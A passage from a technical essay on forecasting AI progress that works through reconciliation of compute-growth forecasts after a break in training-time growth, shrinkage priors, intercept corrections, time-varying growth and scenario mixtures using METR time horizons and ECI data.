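Epoch AI's breakdown of compute growth since 2018 can illustrate the effect on reconciliation. Suppose a forecaster expects training runs to stop getting longer and lowers growth in training time from 1.53x to 1.0x a year, but keeps the direct compute forecast at 4.17x and the old variances. The gap between compute growth and the product of its parts rises from 0.058 to 0.243 in base-10 logarithms. The second row of the table shows the reconciled forecasts.

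| Treatment | Chip speed | Number of chips | Training time | Compute | Compute over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 1.42x | 1.78x | 1.59x | 4.02x | 1,045x |
| Time changed to 1.0x, old variances | 1.45x | 2.07x | 1.19x | 3.57x | 575x |
| Time held at exactly 1.0x | 1.46x | 2.27x | 1.0x | 3.32x | 405x |
| Break applied to compute as well | 1.42x | 1.78x | 1.0x | 2.52x | 101x |

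The compute forecast is out of date because it still includes the growth in training time. Reconciliation lowers it somewhat but spreads the rest of the gap over the other three indicators. In the reconciled projections, training runs start getting longer again and developers buy chips faster than before, although the forecaster had no evidence for either change.

Treating training time as known, by setting its variance to zero, keeps it at 1.0x but makes the forecast for chips worse. The number of chips then grows 2.27x a year, because fewer forecasts can be adjusted to close the gap.

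The mistake is in W. The old variances describe how precisely Epoch AI measured past growth, and by that standard compute is more reliable than either training time or the number of chips. But if training time grows more slowly than forecast, compute does too, by the same amount in logarithms. W should therefore include a large error that the two forecasts share. It cancels out of the gap because compute appears in the constraint with a plus sign and time with a minus sign. When the forecaster fixes time at 1.0x, compute falls with it, and the formula divides only the original gap of 0.058 among the four rates, which gives the last row.

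As in the shrinkage example, the forecaster can get the same answer more simply by reconciling first, then changing training time and recalculating compute from its parts. Developers might respond to the limit by buying more chips, as Epoch AI suggests, but the forecaster should make that a separate assumption.

The gap of 0.243 is a useful warning. With the old variances, it is 3.6 standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in 3,000 cases. However, the gap grew this large only because the forecaster knew about the limit and changed one forecast. If both forecasts had stayed at their old values, the gap would have remained at 0.058 and nothing would have looked wrong.

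Projected growth also depends on the date of the break. With the reconciled rates, compute grows about 100-fold over the five years from December 2026 if training runs have already stopped getting longer. It grows 120-fold if they stop in May 2027 and 370-fold if they stop in September 2029.

### Why shrinkage reacts slowly

Forecasters who shrink their estimates toward an old growth rate respond more slowly to an acceleration, such as the rise in the slope of the ECI frontier from 6 to 14 points a year. Suppose a forecaster knows when the change happened and has a normal prior on the new slope, centred on 6 points a year with standard deviation τ. A new record arrives every two months, with a scatter of 1.1 points around the new line. The table shows the forecaster's average estimate of the slope.

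| Time since the change | Standard error without the prior | Estimate, τ = 1 | Estimate, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.0 | 6.8 | 8.5 |
| 12 months | 1.2 | 9.1 | 11.8 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 12.5 | 13.5 |

After six months, even the wider prior gives a forecast for the following year that is 5.5 points too low, or nearly five months of progress at the new rate. A forecaster who didn't know when the trend changed would react even more slowly.

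The delay comes partly from the shape of the prior. Under a normal prior, the weight on new data depends on their precision but not on how surprising they are. With τ at 1, a slope of 14 after a year is five standard deviations from the forecaster's expectation, yet the estimate moves less than halfway toward it. With a prior that gives a small probability to a large change, the forecaster would react much faster to such a surprise and still ignore small fluctuations.

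### Shorter windows and intercept corrections

Estimating growth only from recent data removes the old trend but makes the estimate noisier. The next table shows the factor by which a five-year forecast typically misses, using Farmer and Lafond's error formula for a random walk with yearly shocks of 0.2 in base-10 logarithms. In the first case, compute growth fell two years ago from 4.02x a year to 2.52x a year.

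| Yearly changes used | Typical miss after the break | Typical miss with no break |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5x | 4.3x |
| 4 | 6.9x | 4.7x |
| 3 | 6.4x | 5.4x |
| 2 | 6.9x | 6.9x |

A three-year window works best after the break, even though one of its three changes comes from the old trend. But it reduces the error only modestly compared with a five-year window, and if no break has occurred, it increases the error by about the same amount. A forecaster should therefore have a good reason to believe in a break before discarding data.

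An intercept correction keeps the old model and adds its latest error to new forecasts. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, tested this on British wages, prices and unemployment. They fitted a model to data up to 1979 and forecast up to 12 quarters ahead from each quarter until 1992. In the model, the three series return to a stable long-run relation. That relation appears to have changed in the 1980s, so the model's forecasts kept moving toward the old relation.

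The table shows the results for earnings. Bias is the average amount by which the forecasts were too high, and spread is the standard deviation of the errors.

| Forecast of earnings | Bias, 4 quarters | Spread, 4 quarters | Bias, 12 quarters | Spread, 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.6% | 3.8% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Add the latest miss | 0.9% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 12.2% |
| Add the average of the last four misses | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.1% | 8.0% |
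| Model without the long-run relation | 1.9% | 2.6% | 7.0% | 2.8% |

Adding the latest miss to the forecasts removed most of the bias but more than tripled the spread at 12 quarters, which made the forecasts less accurate overall. The latest miss contains that quarter's random shock as well as the effect of the break, and the correction repeats both in every future quarter. Clements and Hendry show that, in theory, this more than doubles the error variance. Averaging four misses worked better, but the average gives its full benefit only if all four came after the break. At 12 quarters, the model without the long-run relation was the most accurate for earnings.

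For a random walk with drift, adding the latest year's forecast error to every future year's growth is the same as estimating the trend from that year alone. With yearly shocks of 0.2 orders of magnitude, a five-year forecast of compute made this way would typically be off by a factor of more than 12.

The British results are also a reason not to tie AI forecasts too closely to empirical relations. A forecasting model that kept returning its forecast of tokens per parameter to 20 would have repeated the same mistake while developers trained smaller models on more data.

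### Letting growth rates, weights and constraints vary

A model with time-varying coefficients allows for gradual change without requiring a date for the break. The simplest version lets the growth rate μ follow its own random walk:

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + uₜ

Each yearly change uₜ affects growth in every later year, so if these changes have variance q, the variance of a forecast h years ahead rises by q × h(h + 1)(2h + 1)/6. At five years this is 55q. Suppose growth typically changes by 0.1 a year in base-10 logarithms, enough to turn 5x annual growth into 4x or 6.3x. The 90% prediction interval for compute then extends from the central forecast by a factor of at least 40 in each direction, compared with 11 for constant drift. Such an interval may be realistic, but it is too wide for most planning. It is also hard to estimate q from a short history, so the forecaster mostly has to choose it.

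The relations between forecast errors can change too. In simulations with a break halfway through the history, *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO* (2022) finds that allowing for the break gives significantly more accurate weights for combining forecasts. Five annual errors are too few to do this for AI indicators. A related problem is that intervals are too narrow when forecasters treat an estimated W as known. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* instead puts a prior on W and updates it with past errors, which gives a distribution with heavier tails. But errors from before a break may be a poor guide to W afterwards.

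Constraints can also have some slack. Instead of requiring U′z = 0, the forecaster allows each constraint to miss by an amount with mean zero and covariance matrix R:

z = ŷ − WU(U′WU + R)⁻¹U′ŷ

A large R leaves the base forecasts almost unchanged, and an R of zero gives ordinary reconciliation. Slack suits empirical relations but not identities. In the example where training time changes to 1.0x, slack with a standard deviation of 0.1 keeps growth in the number of chips down to 1.80x a year, but compute remains at 3.97x while its three factors multiply to only 2.7x. The outdated forecast distorts the others less but remains in the projections.

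### Mixing regimes

When a break in trend is possible but uncertain, the forecaster can build a consistent set of forecasts for each regime and assign each regime a probability. In the compute example, training runs might keep getting longer for a while, in which case compute grows 4.02x a year, or they might stop getting longer, in which case it grows 2.52x. In a third regime, runs stop getting longer but developers keep compute growing 4.02x a year by using 2.83x as many chips each year. Every simulated future belongs to one regime and satisfies the identity, which avoids the compromise that raised growth in training time to 1.19x.

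The OECD's four scenarios, which it presents as a baseline for analysing future developments, could serve as regimes for capability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) illustrates each scenario with a rule for METR's time horizon. The last column applies these rules to GPT-5's horizon of 26 minutes at 80% success in August 2025.

| Scenario | Rule | Time horizon in mid-2030 |
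|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | The horizon doubles once, then stays level | 52 minutes |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 12 hours |
| Progress continues | The horizon doubles every seven months | About 145 hours |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month |

Hobbs and colleagues stop at one month because they assume the time horizon is no longer a useful measure beyond that length. They extended trends, interviewed experts and reviewed the literature, and concluded that the evidence couldn't rule out any of the scenarios. They don't say how probable each scenario is, so a forecaster who wants a mixture has to supply the probabilities.

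The rules are also somewhat arbitrary. Hobbs and colleagues say that the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, but in 2034 if each were only 3% faster. All the rules start from a doubling time of seven months, whereas METR's revised data for 2024 and 2025 give about four months. The accelerating path would not reach that pace until early 2028.

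New data can change the weights. The ECI record rose from GPT-5's 150 points to 162 by June 2026, so a stall beginning in late 2025 is no longer plausible, though one could still begin later. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* predicts that capabilities will keep increasing. It adds that even if progress slows significantly, developers could still make gains by finding new ways to integrate AI and turn it into products.

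A mixture works only if it includes a regime close to what happens. It also makes the forecaster's judgement more important, because a few years of data can't establish how often AI trends break.

### A capability with no trend to extend

In its September 2025 study *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI wrote that AI had not yet shown much improvement with scale at proving substantive new theorems without human help. It expected existing benchmark trends to continue, which meant AI could help mathematicians formalise proof sketches by 2030. In 2026, AI settled several famous open problems in mathematics.

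No trend method could have projected this from earlier results on the task itself, because a line fitted to a series of failures is flat. Failures also don't show how far away success is. If models fail 100 independent attempts, the forecaster can only conclude that their success rate is probably below 3%.

Even with steady progress, such a task can look impossible until shortly before models can do it. Suppose models succeed at a task 0.1% of the time, and their success rate rises with capability as it does on the ARC-AGI benchmark. If the ECI rises 14 points a year, the success rate reaches 2% after one year, 26% after two and 87% after three. At the start, 100 attempts would most likely produce no successes, and the forecaster could not distinguish this task from one that models would be unable to do for decades.

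Epoch AI acknowledged that algorithmic breakthroughs sometimes occur in areas where AI struggles and are inherently hard to predict. It described its projections as a minimum, covering tasks on which models were already improving. A forecaster could have added a scenario in which AI began proving important theorems within a year, but would have had no trend to help estimate its probability.
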